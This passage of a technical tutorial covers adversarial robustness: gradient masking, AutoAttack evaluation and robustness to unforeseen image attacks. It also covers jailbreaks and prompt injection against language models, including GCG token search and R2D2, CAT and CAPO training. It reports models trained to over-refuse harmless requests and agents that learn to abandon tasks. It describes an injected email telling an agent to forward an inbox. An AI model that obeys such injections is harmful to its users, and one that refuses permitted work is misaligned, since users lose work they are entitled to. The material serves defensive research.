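5. Find the highest robust accuracy. Among the checkpoints within one point of it, keep the one with the highest clean accuracy.

Brooks and colleagues used a similar check, with 1,024 held-out images and 20-step PGD, and kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. Such a check adds less than 4% to the computation for an epoch. Attacking 1,000 images with 20 steps takes about 20,000 passes through the network, while an epoch of 10-step PGD training on the other 49,000 CIFAR-10 images takes about 539,000.

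The one-point margin in step 5 allows for chance differences in score. If two equally robust checkpoints give different results on 50 of the 1,000 images, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so choosing the highest score would often mean choosing by chance. A larger held-out set allows a narrower margin.

All the numbers in the following table are invented. The learning rate drops to a tenth after epochs 100 and 150.

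| Epoch | Training loss under attack | Robust validation accuracy | Clean validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.42 | 45.3% | 76.9% |
| 99 | 1.36 | 45.0% | 78.2% |
| 101 | 1.18 | 51.6% | 81.5% |
| 104 | 1.09 | 52.4% | 82.0% |
| 108 | 1.02 | 52.1% | 83.1% |
| 120 | 0.86 | 49.7% | 83.6% |
| 150 | 0.66 | 46.8% | 84.2% |
| 200 | 0.41 | 44.9% | 84.8% |

Training loss and clean accuracy are both best at epoch 200, which is the least robust checkpoint in the table. A rule that stopped training after any 20 epochs without improvement could have ended the run at epoch 80, before the jump in robustness that followed the learning-rate cut. The procedure above ends training at epoch 124, 20 epochs after the peak, and avoids the last 76 epochs.

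Epoch 104 has the highest robust accuracy, but epochs 101 and 108 are within one point of it. Compared with epoch 104, epoch 108 classifies three fewer of the 1,000 attacked images correctly but eleven more of the clean ones, so the developer keeps epoch 108.

Clean accuracy could matter more if attacks are rare. If all mistakes are equally serious, epoch 200 is a better choice than epoch 108 when attackers alter fewer than about 19% of inputs, because it classifies more inputs correctly overall. But an ordinary network like the one Mądry and colleagues trained would do better than either over that whole range. A developer who requires a minimum clean accuracy can instead exclude every checkpoint below it before comparing robust accuracy.

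The held-out score is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. One model that Brooks and colleagues trained with a margin-based loss had 49.26% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD, but only 0.13% under the full AutoAttack.

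## Testing the trained model with stronger attacks and attacks of other kinds

A stronger attack can show that a model only looked robust, as AutoAttack did with a model that Brooks and colleagues trained. But even a perfect search covers only the perturbation set S, and a real attacker may shift an image's colours, bend its outlines or add snow to it. Robust accuracy can look too high because the test attack searched S badly or because real attacks fall outside S, so a developer has to test for both.

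### When gradients mislead the attack

Gradient masking hides adversarial examples from PGD without removing them, so an attacker who searches differently can still find them. One-step training can cause it by accident. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design causes masking and described three ways this happens.

Some defences process the image with an operation that has no useful gradient, such as rounding every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16. The gradient of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so PGD gets no direction to move in. Yet raising a pixel from 118 to 121 changes its rounded value from 112 to 128, so small changes can still cause a misclassification. Athalye and colleagues apply the rounding as usual when they compute the model's output, but treat it as if it returned its input unchanged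 when they compute the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, and the attack may need more steps, but the direction is good enough for the attack to work.

Other defences transform each image at random, so a single gradient reflects only one random draw, but the attacker can average the gradients from many draws. A third group runs the image through a long loop of computations, which can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can then search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, without having to differentiate through it.

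Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences from one major conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely, leaving 0% to 9% accuracy, and one partly, leaving 55%. Some of the seven papers also recommended adversarial training, but these figures are for the defences without it. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, in line with its original results.

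The same paper lists five signs of masking. Each is something that shouldn't happen if the gradient attack is working.

| Warning sign | Why it suggests a failed search |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack fools more images than a multi-step attack | More steps should find inputs at least as damaging |
| Attacks without access to the model's gradients do better than attacks with access | An attacker who has the model can also run every attack that doesn't need it |
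| An attack with no size limit leaves some images correctly classified | Without a limit, the attacker can swap in an image of another class |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none | Following a useful gradient should beat guessing |
| A larger ε doesn't raise the attack's success rate | The larger set contains every change in the smaller one |

The 2017 CIFAR-10 network shows none of the signs that can be checked from its published results. Tramèr and colleagues studied an ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks, and it does show the first sign.

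A model can pass all five checks and still have masked gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network. The paper argues that it isn't sufficient, because the five signs don't cover every case. Athalye and colleagues had given a similar warning themselves.

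### What AutoAttack runs

Large logits alone can also mask a network's gradients. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum weighted by the probabilities of the wrong classes. If the correct logit is 200 above the only other one, the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD can't change the input. Dividing both logits by 100 doesn't change the predicted class, but it raises the wrong class's probability to 0.12, and the attack works again. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value until they rescaled its logits.

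They proposed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(correct logit − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

With logits of 6, 4 and 1, where the first class is correct, the DLR is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4. With logits of 600, 400 and 100, it is still −0.4. As with the margin loss, a positive value means the model is wrong.

AutoAttack runs one attack with this loss, one with cross-entropy, and two that search in other ways. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

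| Attack | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Gradient steps that raise the loss | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Gradient steps towards one wrong class at a time | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square Attack | Tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, without gradients | 5,000 tries |

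A developer doesn't have to tune any of these. Auto-PGD sets its own step size by checking its progress at fixed points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size didn't change at that check.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD attack and 54.00% under Auto-PGD, both using cross-entropy loss. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%.

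Croce and Hein then ran the full set of attacks on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Some of the teams had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences. Croce and Hein think guidelines aren't enough if each team still has to tune its own attack.

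AutoAttack is meant as a minimum test, because an attack designed for a particular model can do better. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench therefore lists the best known estimate from any attack beside each defence's AutoAttack accuracy. Because of this estimate, the CIFAR-10 model with the highest AutoAttack accuracy ranks second.

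### A procedure for testing within the perturbation set

1. Choose ε and the test images before running any attack, and measure clean accuracy. With 1,000 images, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so use the whole test set for the final figure if possible.
2. Run FGSM, then PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, and then PGD with several restarts. Accuracy should fall and level off. If it is still falling at 100 steps, keep going.
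3. Double ε repeatedly. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, accuracy has to reach zero by ε = 1, where the attacker can replace the image with any other. With ten equally common classes, it should be no more than 10% by ε = 0.5, where every image can become the same grey.
4. Take some of the images on which PGD failed and attack them without the model's gradients. Use examples made on a separately trained copy, and for a few images try 100,000 random points in S. If these attacks fool the model often, PGD was searching badly.
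5. Run AutoAttack and report that accuracy.
6. If the model rounds its inputs, uses randomness, runs an optimisation loop or has some other unusual component, write an adaptive attack for that component and report the lower of the two accuracies.

AutoAttack takes at least 1,900 gradient steps on an image that it fails to make the model misclassify, compared with 20 for the PGD attack that a developer might run after each epoch. It is too slow for choosing among hundreds of checkpoints, but a developer can run it on the best few.

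### Why protection need not extend beyond the training set

The training objective includes only the worst loss over S. Two models can have the same loss everywhere in S and behave completely differently just outside it, yet the objective is the same for both. The conjecture that PGD represents all gradient-based attacks also concerns only changes in S, so it doesn't apply to attacks outside S.

For CIFAR-10, neither of the two most common sets contains the other. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, an attacker who changes only one of an image's 3,072 values can change it by about 128 brightness levels, which is 16 times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. An attacker who instead changes every value by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255 = 1.74, about 3.5 times the ℓ2 limit. A developer can't simply enlarge the ℓ∞ set to cover the ℓ2 set, because that would take ε = 0.5, which is large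 enough to erase any image.

To see what can go wrong, suppose two linear models both have a clean margin of 0.2 on the same image. One puts a weight of 1 on a single input value, and the other spreads the same total weight evenly over all 3,072.

| | All weight on one value | Weight spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm of the weights | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 norm of the weights | 1 | 0.018 |
| Margin under ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
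| Margin under ℓ2 attack, 0.5 | −0.300 | 0.191 |

The ℓ∞ adversarial training loss on this image is the same for both models, but an ℓ2 attack fools only the first. Because ℓ∞ training, like Lasso, favors a few large weights, it may even lead to models like the first.

Many realistic changes lie far outside both sets. StAdv, a standard spatial attack, moves pixels by small distances. Moving the edge between a black and a white area by one pixel changes the values there by the full 255 levels, although a person would hardly notice.

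### How far protection carries over in practice

Mądry and colleagues tested their networks with limits other than the one used in training. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the training limit of 0.3. But the network seemed to resist ℓ2 attacks, which it had never trained on. It kept good accuracy even at an ℓ2 limit of 4.5, where some of the changed digits could confuse a person.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, traced much of that apparent protection to gradient masking. Under gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, an ℓ∞-trained MNIST network had a lower training loss than networks trained directly on those attacks, yet only the directly trained networks seemed to be genuinely robust to them. The brightness thresholds in the 2017 network suggest how gradient masking can happen. A filter that ignores small changes to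 dark pixels has a gradient of zero there, so a gradient-based attack can't detect that a larger change would cross the threshold. An attack that doesn't use gradients can still try the larger change. An ℓ2 limit of 4.5 lets an attack raise 126 of the 784 pixels by 0.4 each.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 models on larger photographs, from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and tested them on attacks that most of the models had not been trained on. A model's score for an attack is its total accuracy over six attack sizes, as a percentage of the total for models trained on that attack. The last column averages the scores for six attacks: ℓ1, image warping, changes to JPEG coefficients, fog, snow and a textured noise called Gabor noise. Limits are on the 0–255 scale.

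| Training | Clean accuracy | Score, ℓ∞ attack | Score, ℓ2 attack | Average score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, limit 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Light ℓ∞ training helped against every group of attacks. Raising the limit from 4 to 16 then added 17 points against ℓ∞ attacks but lost 14 against ℓ2 attacks and 5 against the others. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of this loss, since the ℓ2-trained model had similar clean accuracy and the best average score.

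The size of the test attack also matters. An ℓ2-trained model looked robust to mild warping but failed under stronger warping. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of the same work, warns that testing too narrow a range of sizes can reverse the conclusion, and recommends testing up to the largest size at which people can still recognise the images.

A 2023 revision by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the benchmark, called ImageNet-UA, to nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Each attack still uses PGD, but to search over the settings of an effect applied to the image, such as the intensity of individual snowflakes. Eight attacks make up the main test. The table gives plain accuracy for a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet.

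| | Ordinary training | ℓ∞ training, 8/255 | ℓ2 training, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | 0.0% | 38.9% | 34.1% |
| JPEG (changes in compressed form) | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic (warping) | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood (ring pattern) | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch (shifted colour bands) | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope (coloured shapes) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
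| Pixel (blocky averaging) | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor (textured noise) | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Average of the eight | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline because of its higher average, but its whole lead comes from the JPEG attack. Without that attack, ℓ∞ training averages 10.4% and ℓ2 training 10.2%. On CIFAR-10, ℓ2 training led 45.8% to 41.5%, but the difference disappeared when both networks also trained on 50 million generated images.

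Some models did relatively well on the eight attacks despite having little or no robustness to ℓ∞ changes. DINOv2, a large transformer trained on unlabelled images, averaged 27.7%, with 86.1% clean accuracy but only 15.3% under the ℓ∞ attack. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern convolutional network, averaged 19.2% with no ℓ∞ robustness. Better general training can evidently protect against unfamiliar attacks more than adversarial training protects an older network, although 27.7% is still low.

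Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison of defences on CIFAR-10, *MultiRobustBench*. They tested 16 defended models with nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Like Kang and colleagues, they scored each model by dividing its accuracy under an attack by that of a network trained on the same attack. The best average score over all 180 attacks was 67.76%, but no model scored above 3.30% on its worst attack. If a network trained on that attack has 60% accuracy, a score of 3.30% means the defended model has about 2%. A model that gave every image the same label would have 10% accuracy under any attack.

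That figure depends on one attack out of 180, so it exaggerates how badly these models do against a typical attacker. The averages for each attack type are less extreme, but no model exceeded 38.48% of the specialised network's accuracy against elastic warping, or 50.35% against StAdv.

Some methods that improve robustness to a known attack also had different effects here. With perceptual adversarial training, which limits how different the altered image can look from the original, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst score, because the models became more vulnerable to elastic attacks. Adding a million generated images raised the average and left the worst score about the same.

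### Where protection did carry over

The model with the second-highest average score in *MultiRobustBench* trained only on ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 0.5, which cover less than 3% of the attacks tested. It scored 65.44%, close to the 67.76% of a model trained on three norms. Both used additional training images.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, report some cases where robustness to the training attack carried over completely to a new attack. They counted an image as robust only if the model resisted both attacks. A ResNet-18 trained on ℓ∞ attacks had 47.47% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack alone, and the same accuracy when they added an attack that shifts colours. Adding StAdv instead reduced it to 4.38%.

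Adding ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 1 to the test did not lower an ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, probably because the images are larger. At 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 12.2, so an ℓ2 attack with a limit of 1 is comparatively weak unless it concentrates the change on a few pixels.

Protection therefore seems to carry over best to attacks that make changes of a similar kind, or much smaller ones, and worst to attacks that move parts of the image.

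### Training on several attacks

A developer who knows which attacks to expect can train the model on all of them. One way is to run every attack on each image and train on the result with the highest loss, which is ordinary adversarial training on the union of the perturbation sets. Another is to train on the average loss over all the attacks.

Averaging the loss over several attacks can hide a weakness to one of them. A model with losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 2.0 under three attacks has an average loss of 0.8, the same as a model with a loss of 0.8 under each. Training on the maximum loss favours the second model, because its maximum is 0.8 and the first model's is 2.0.

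Both versions take much more computation than training on one attack. With 10-step attacks, training on one takes 11 passes per weight update, while training on the maximum of three takes about 31 and training on their average takes 33. Choosing one attack at random for each batch avoids most of the extra computation, but the model still has to learn a harder task. In Yan and colleagues' experiments with SGD, a WideResNet-34-10 trained on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks was about 6 points less robust to the union of three norms than one trained only on ℓ∞ attacks was to ℓ∞ attacks.

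Training on several attacks can also mask gradients. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter found that this often happened in MNIST networks trained on the maximum or average loss across the attacks. These networks did reasonably well against gradient attacks, but the one trained on the average was weak against strong ℓ1 attacks that use only the model's decisions. The results also depended heavily on the training settings.

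Their alternative, multi steepest descent, combines the norms within one attack. At each step it computes the best small move for each norm, brings each result back into that norm's allowed set, and continues from the one with the highest loss. For example, if the gradient for three pixels is (3, 4, 0), the ℓ∞ move changes the first two equally, the ℓ2 move changes them in the ratio 3 to 4, and the ℓ1 move changes only the second. Running three separate attacks would miss any adversarial example that the search can reach only by switching between norms.

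Training on several norms can improve robustness to other kinds of attack, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a method that trains a second network to generate useful noise for three norms. They report average accuracy of 51.1% against their unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 21.4% for the best single-norm network. Elsewhere in the paper, a single-norm network of the same design scores 45.8%, so the real gain may be closer to 5 points unless the two tests used different settings. On ImageNet-100, Kang and colleagues found that adding more attacks to training did not easily improve on the ℓ2 baseline.

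### Perceptual distance and limits on the model's features

A developer who can't list the attacks can try to define S as the changes people wouldn't notice. Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi introduced in 2021, measures the distance between two images by comparing the internal signals they produce in an image classifier. A slight warp changes many pixel values but may change those signals only a little, so S can include spatial changes that a small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit excludes.

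Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal asked more generally when training on a set S protects against a larger set T that contains it. They measured how far an attacker can move the model's internal features, written h(x). The variation over a set is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images:

V(h, T) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

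Their main result limits how much the expected worst-case loss can grow when the attacker switches from S to T:

loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρσ · V(h, T)

Here σ limits how fast the model's output can change as its features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change as the output changes. The worst input in S and the worst input in T both belong to T, so the distance between their features is at most the variation. If the features are the logits, σ is 1, and for cross-entropy ρ is √2. With a variation of 2, the new attack can therefore add at most about 2.8 to the loss.

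The developer can't compute V(h, T) without knowing T, so the method needs a rule that limits the variation over T when the variation over S is small. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal proved that such a rule exists for a class of linear feature extractors when the attacks have norm limits. In general, no such rule exists if S contains only the original image. The variation over S is then always zero, whatever the model does on other images, so ordinary training gives the developer no variation to control.

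The neural-network experiments measured the relationship on 315 saved checkpoints for each training attack. In networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, adding ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 did not increase the variation. In networks trained on ℓ2 attacks of 0.5, adding ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 increased it by a factor of up to 16. In a linear model, that factor could be at most 1.74/0.5, or about 3.5, because no allowed ℓ∞ change has an ℓ2 size above 1.74. At least some of these networks must therefore change much faster beyond the ℓ2 limit used in training than within it.

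Variation regularisation adds λ times the variation over S to the adversarial training loss. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each column after the training attack column counts an image as robust only if the model also resists the training attack on that image. The last column combines ℓ∞ attacks of 12/255, ℓ2 attacks of 1, StAdv, colour shifts and the training attack.

| Training | Clean | Training attack | With ℓ∞, 12/255 | With StAdv | With all attacks |
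|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 82.83% | 47.47% | 28.09% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| ℓ∞ with λ = 0.5 | 72.91% | 48.84% | 33.69% | 18.62% | 12.59% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 6.44% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| ℓ2 with λ = 1 | 85.21% | 67.38% | 13.43% | 34.40% | 11.77% |

The penalty raised accuracy against all the attacks together by 10 to 11 points. It lowered clean accuracy by 10 points with ℓ∞ training but only 3 with ℓ2 training. It takes extra computation, because training needs another search for the pair of images whose features differ most.

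The penalty had a larger effect on some versions of perceptual training. The next table uses a ResNet-50 and a slightly easier combination of attacks, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, so its union column isn't directly comparable with the one above. LPA, a strong attack that uses the perceptual distance, has a limit of 0.5 here.

| Perceptual limit in training | λ | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | StAdv | Union of four attacks | LPA |
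|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6% | 38.8% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1% | 31.4% | 44.9% | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5% | 29.4% | 61.8% | 28.8% | 30.8% |

Perceptual training alone protects well against StAdv only at the larger limit, where the model loses 15 points of clean accuracy. With the penalty, the smaller limit gives nearly the same protection against the four attacks combined, and clean accuracy is 85.1%. Without the penalty, the model is also far from robust to attacks measured by the perceptual distance it trained on. The model trained with a limit of 1 had only 9.8% accuracy under an LPA attack with a limit of 0.5.

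These experiments are stronger evidence for the penalty than the theory behind it is. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal say that their bound can be quite loose and may predict the loss under new attacks poorly. They also don't know whether the rule connecting S to T holds for neural networks in general. But the gains extend to another dataset, the 100-class ImageNet subset, where Kaufmann and colleagues found that perceptual training raised average accuracy against unforeseen attacks from 22.6% to 26.2%, and that the penalty raised it to 29.5%.

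Adding ordinary data augmentation may take less extra compute. Kaufmann and colleagues combined ℓ∞ training with PixMix, which mixes training images with other pictures. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, this raised accuracy against unforeseen attacks from 41.4% to 47.4%, and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. PixMix alone reached only 15.0% against unforeseen attacks.

### Updating the model when new attacks appear

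A developer can also start with a robust model and fine-tune it on additional attacks. *Generalizing Robustness from ℓp to Unforeseen Attack via Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes a method that tests robustness on individual images, runs a warm-up phase, and then adjusts how often it samples each attack as fine-tuning proceeds. The paper reports that the method improves overall robustness while maintaining clean accuracy. The method helps balance several attacks, but someone still has to supply them.

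Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue in the position paper *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* that no single model is likely to withstand every future attack, so developers should plan for updates. They define a resilient model as one that keeps its error low on known attacks and on clean images, does not fail too badly when a new attack appears, and recovers within a set time. For example, a developer might accept 50% error on known attacks and 80% on a new one if an update reduces the error on the new attack to 50% within a week.

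Training against an attack is easier when the developer has a full description of it, because the developer can then generate new examples and train on them. A developer who has only the altered images users have submitted first has to work out what kind of change the attacker is making. Language models pose this problem too, since no norm describes all the prompts an attacker might write.

The new attack keeps working until the update is ready. Each update must also protect against all the earlier attacks, so the developer again faces the drawbacks of training on several attacks, and the number of attacks grows each time.

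## Finding worst-case inputs for language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can change a pixel in small steps that raise the loss, but has to replace a token such as "cat" with a whole different token, because there is none a small step away along the gradient. The number of combinations grows quickly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ ways to add ten tokens to a prompt.

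Text also has no norm that defines which changes are allowed. Changes to an image have to be small, but a language model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt, as Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. The attacker may therefore change the prompt's wording, length or language. In practice, researchers define the perturbation set by the attack they use, for example all prompts made by adding ten tokens to the end of the original.

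Failure is also harder to measure, because free text has no correct label to compare with. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a second language model to judge each answer in *HarmBench*, a widely used set of tests. An answer counts as a failure if the tested model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if, for example, the malicious code it wrote doesn't work. Such judges make mistakes in both directions, so small differences in attack success rate between papers mean little. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found several harmful answers that the HarmBench judge had marked as safe. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a different judge and estimated that in some cases most of the "successful" attacks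 might be false alarms.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request it should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user places instructions in data that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from the user's task.

Suppose a user asks an agent, a language model that can use tools, to summarise the day's emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent forwards the inbox. If the agent stops work when it reads the instruction, the attack fails, but the user gets no summary. Refusing is the right response to a jailbreak, but here the agent should ignore the injected instruction and still use the rest of the email in its summary.

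*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges an agent by what it did. It measures the share of attacked tasks on which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, the share on which it still finished the user's task, and the share of tasks it finishes when nobody attacks. Earlier defences trained models, mostly with templated or handwritten injections, to act on contaminated data as they would on clean data. The paper warns that if training only rewards or penalises the outcome of a whole task, agents can learn to give up whenever the data looks suspicious.

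Researchers developed the gradient methods below mainly against jailbreaks. The methods don't directly apply to agents, which alternate between writing text and calling tools, because gradients can't pass through a tool call. For agents, developers often use attackers trained by reinforcement learning instead.

### What the model learns from an attacked prompt

An attack on an image classifier usually raises the loss on the correct label. Jailbreak training normally gives the attacker a target, a particular harmful answer ŷ, and the inner maximisation looks for the change that makes ŷ most likely. The outer minimisation then combines three losses:

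- a "toward" loss, −log p(y), which falls as a refusal y becomes more likely under attack;
- an "away" loss, which falls as the harmful answer ŷ becomes less likely under attack;
- an ordinary training loss on harmless conversations.

Without the third loss, a model could do well by refusing everything.

The formula for the away loss affects how strongly training keeps lowering p, the probability of the harmful answer. Mazeika and colleagues use −log(1 − p), which drops by only 0.009 when p falls from 0.01 to 0.001, so training soon does little to lower p further. Xhonneux and colleagues use log p, which drops by 2.3 over the same change and has no lower limit. In early experiments, this loss tended to dominate training, and models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added a cut-off, beyond which further drops in the away loss have almost no effect on training.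 They also tried −log(1 − p) and found no model that was both robust and useful.

### Searching over tokens

An attacker can't follow a gradient from one token to the next, but can use it to estimate which replacements might help. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the token search that most of these studies use, shortlists replacements this way, runs the model on several hundred of them, keeps the best one and repeats. The result is usually a meaningless string at the end of the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG takes 20 minutes on an A100 GPU to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion weights.

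The R2D2 training method saves time by reusing attacks, an idea taken from free adversarial training. It keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts. At each of 500 weight updates, it draws eight prompts from the pool, improves them with five GCG steps against the current model, and trains on the results. After every 50 updates, it restarts a fifth of the pool so that the attacks don't all become alike. The whole run took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours, whereas building eight attacks from scratch at every update would take about 1,300 GPU-hours.

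GCG succeeded on 5.9% of attempts against the trained model, a version of Zephyr 7B, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. R2D2 improved robustness to every attack tested, but it helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request in ordinary English.

R2D2 also made the model refuse too much. Xhonneux and colleagues gave the model 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, like the harmful ones in its training data, and it answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and the same polite opening got it to explain how to build a bomb. Training had evidently taught it to refuse partly based on a request's grammar. Standard knowledge tests did not reveal the excess refusals because they usually leave out the chat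 template, the formatting that marks a user's turn.

Training on shorter attacks would reduce the compute needed for token search. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) argues that training on added strings of length proportional to √M is enough to defend against added strings of length M. If that holds, a developer who expects strings four times as long only needs to double the length used in training. The paper's experiments on open models support this relationship, but it applies only to strings added at the end of a prompt.

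### Perturbing embeddings

The first layer of a language model turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Embeddings are continuous, so the attacker can change them with gradient steps, as in PGD. The perturbed embeddings usually match no real token, so nobody could type them into a chat window. Xhonneux and colleagues asked whether training on them would still protect against attacks made of real text.

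Their perturbation set lets the attacker move each token's embedding by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε, which they set to a small fraction of the average embedding's length. The attack takes ten steps. Their first method, CAT, trains on the toward, away and ordinary losses. The second, CAPO, needs no harmless conversations. It compares the model under attack with the original model without an attack, and trains on

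(h − 1/(2β))²

where h is the logarithm of how many times larger the ratio p(y)/p(ŷ) has become. With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, when the refusal has gained on the harmful answer by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Pushing further raises the loss again, which discourages the model from drifting towards refusing everything.

Ten embedding steps take 20 forward and backward passes, while R2D2's five GCG steps take 2,570. Xhonneux and colleagues counted 166 million passes for a full R2D2 run, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT, and concluded that CAPO and CAT, their own methods, need at least 299 times less computation. They assumed 2,000 weight updates for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500, which would reduce the saving to about 75 times for CAPO and 177 times for CAT.

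The table shows the share of 40 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. The in-context attack puts 64 examples of compliant answers before the request. CAT and CAPO trained on none of these attacks, and R2D2 trained only on GCG.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | In-context | Harmless requests answered |
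|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 85% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 0% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% | 90% |

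Two entries are uncertain. The paper's text gives 40% for PAIR against R2D2. Its table lists the third Zephyr model under CAPO, but the text and training settings indicate CAT.

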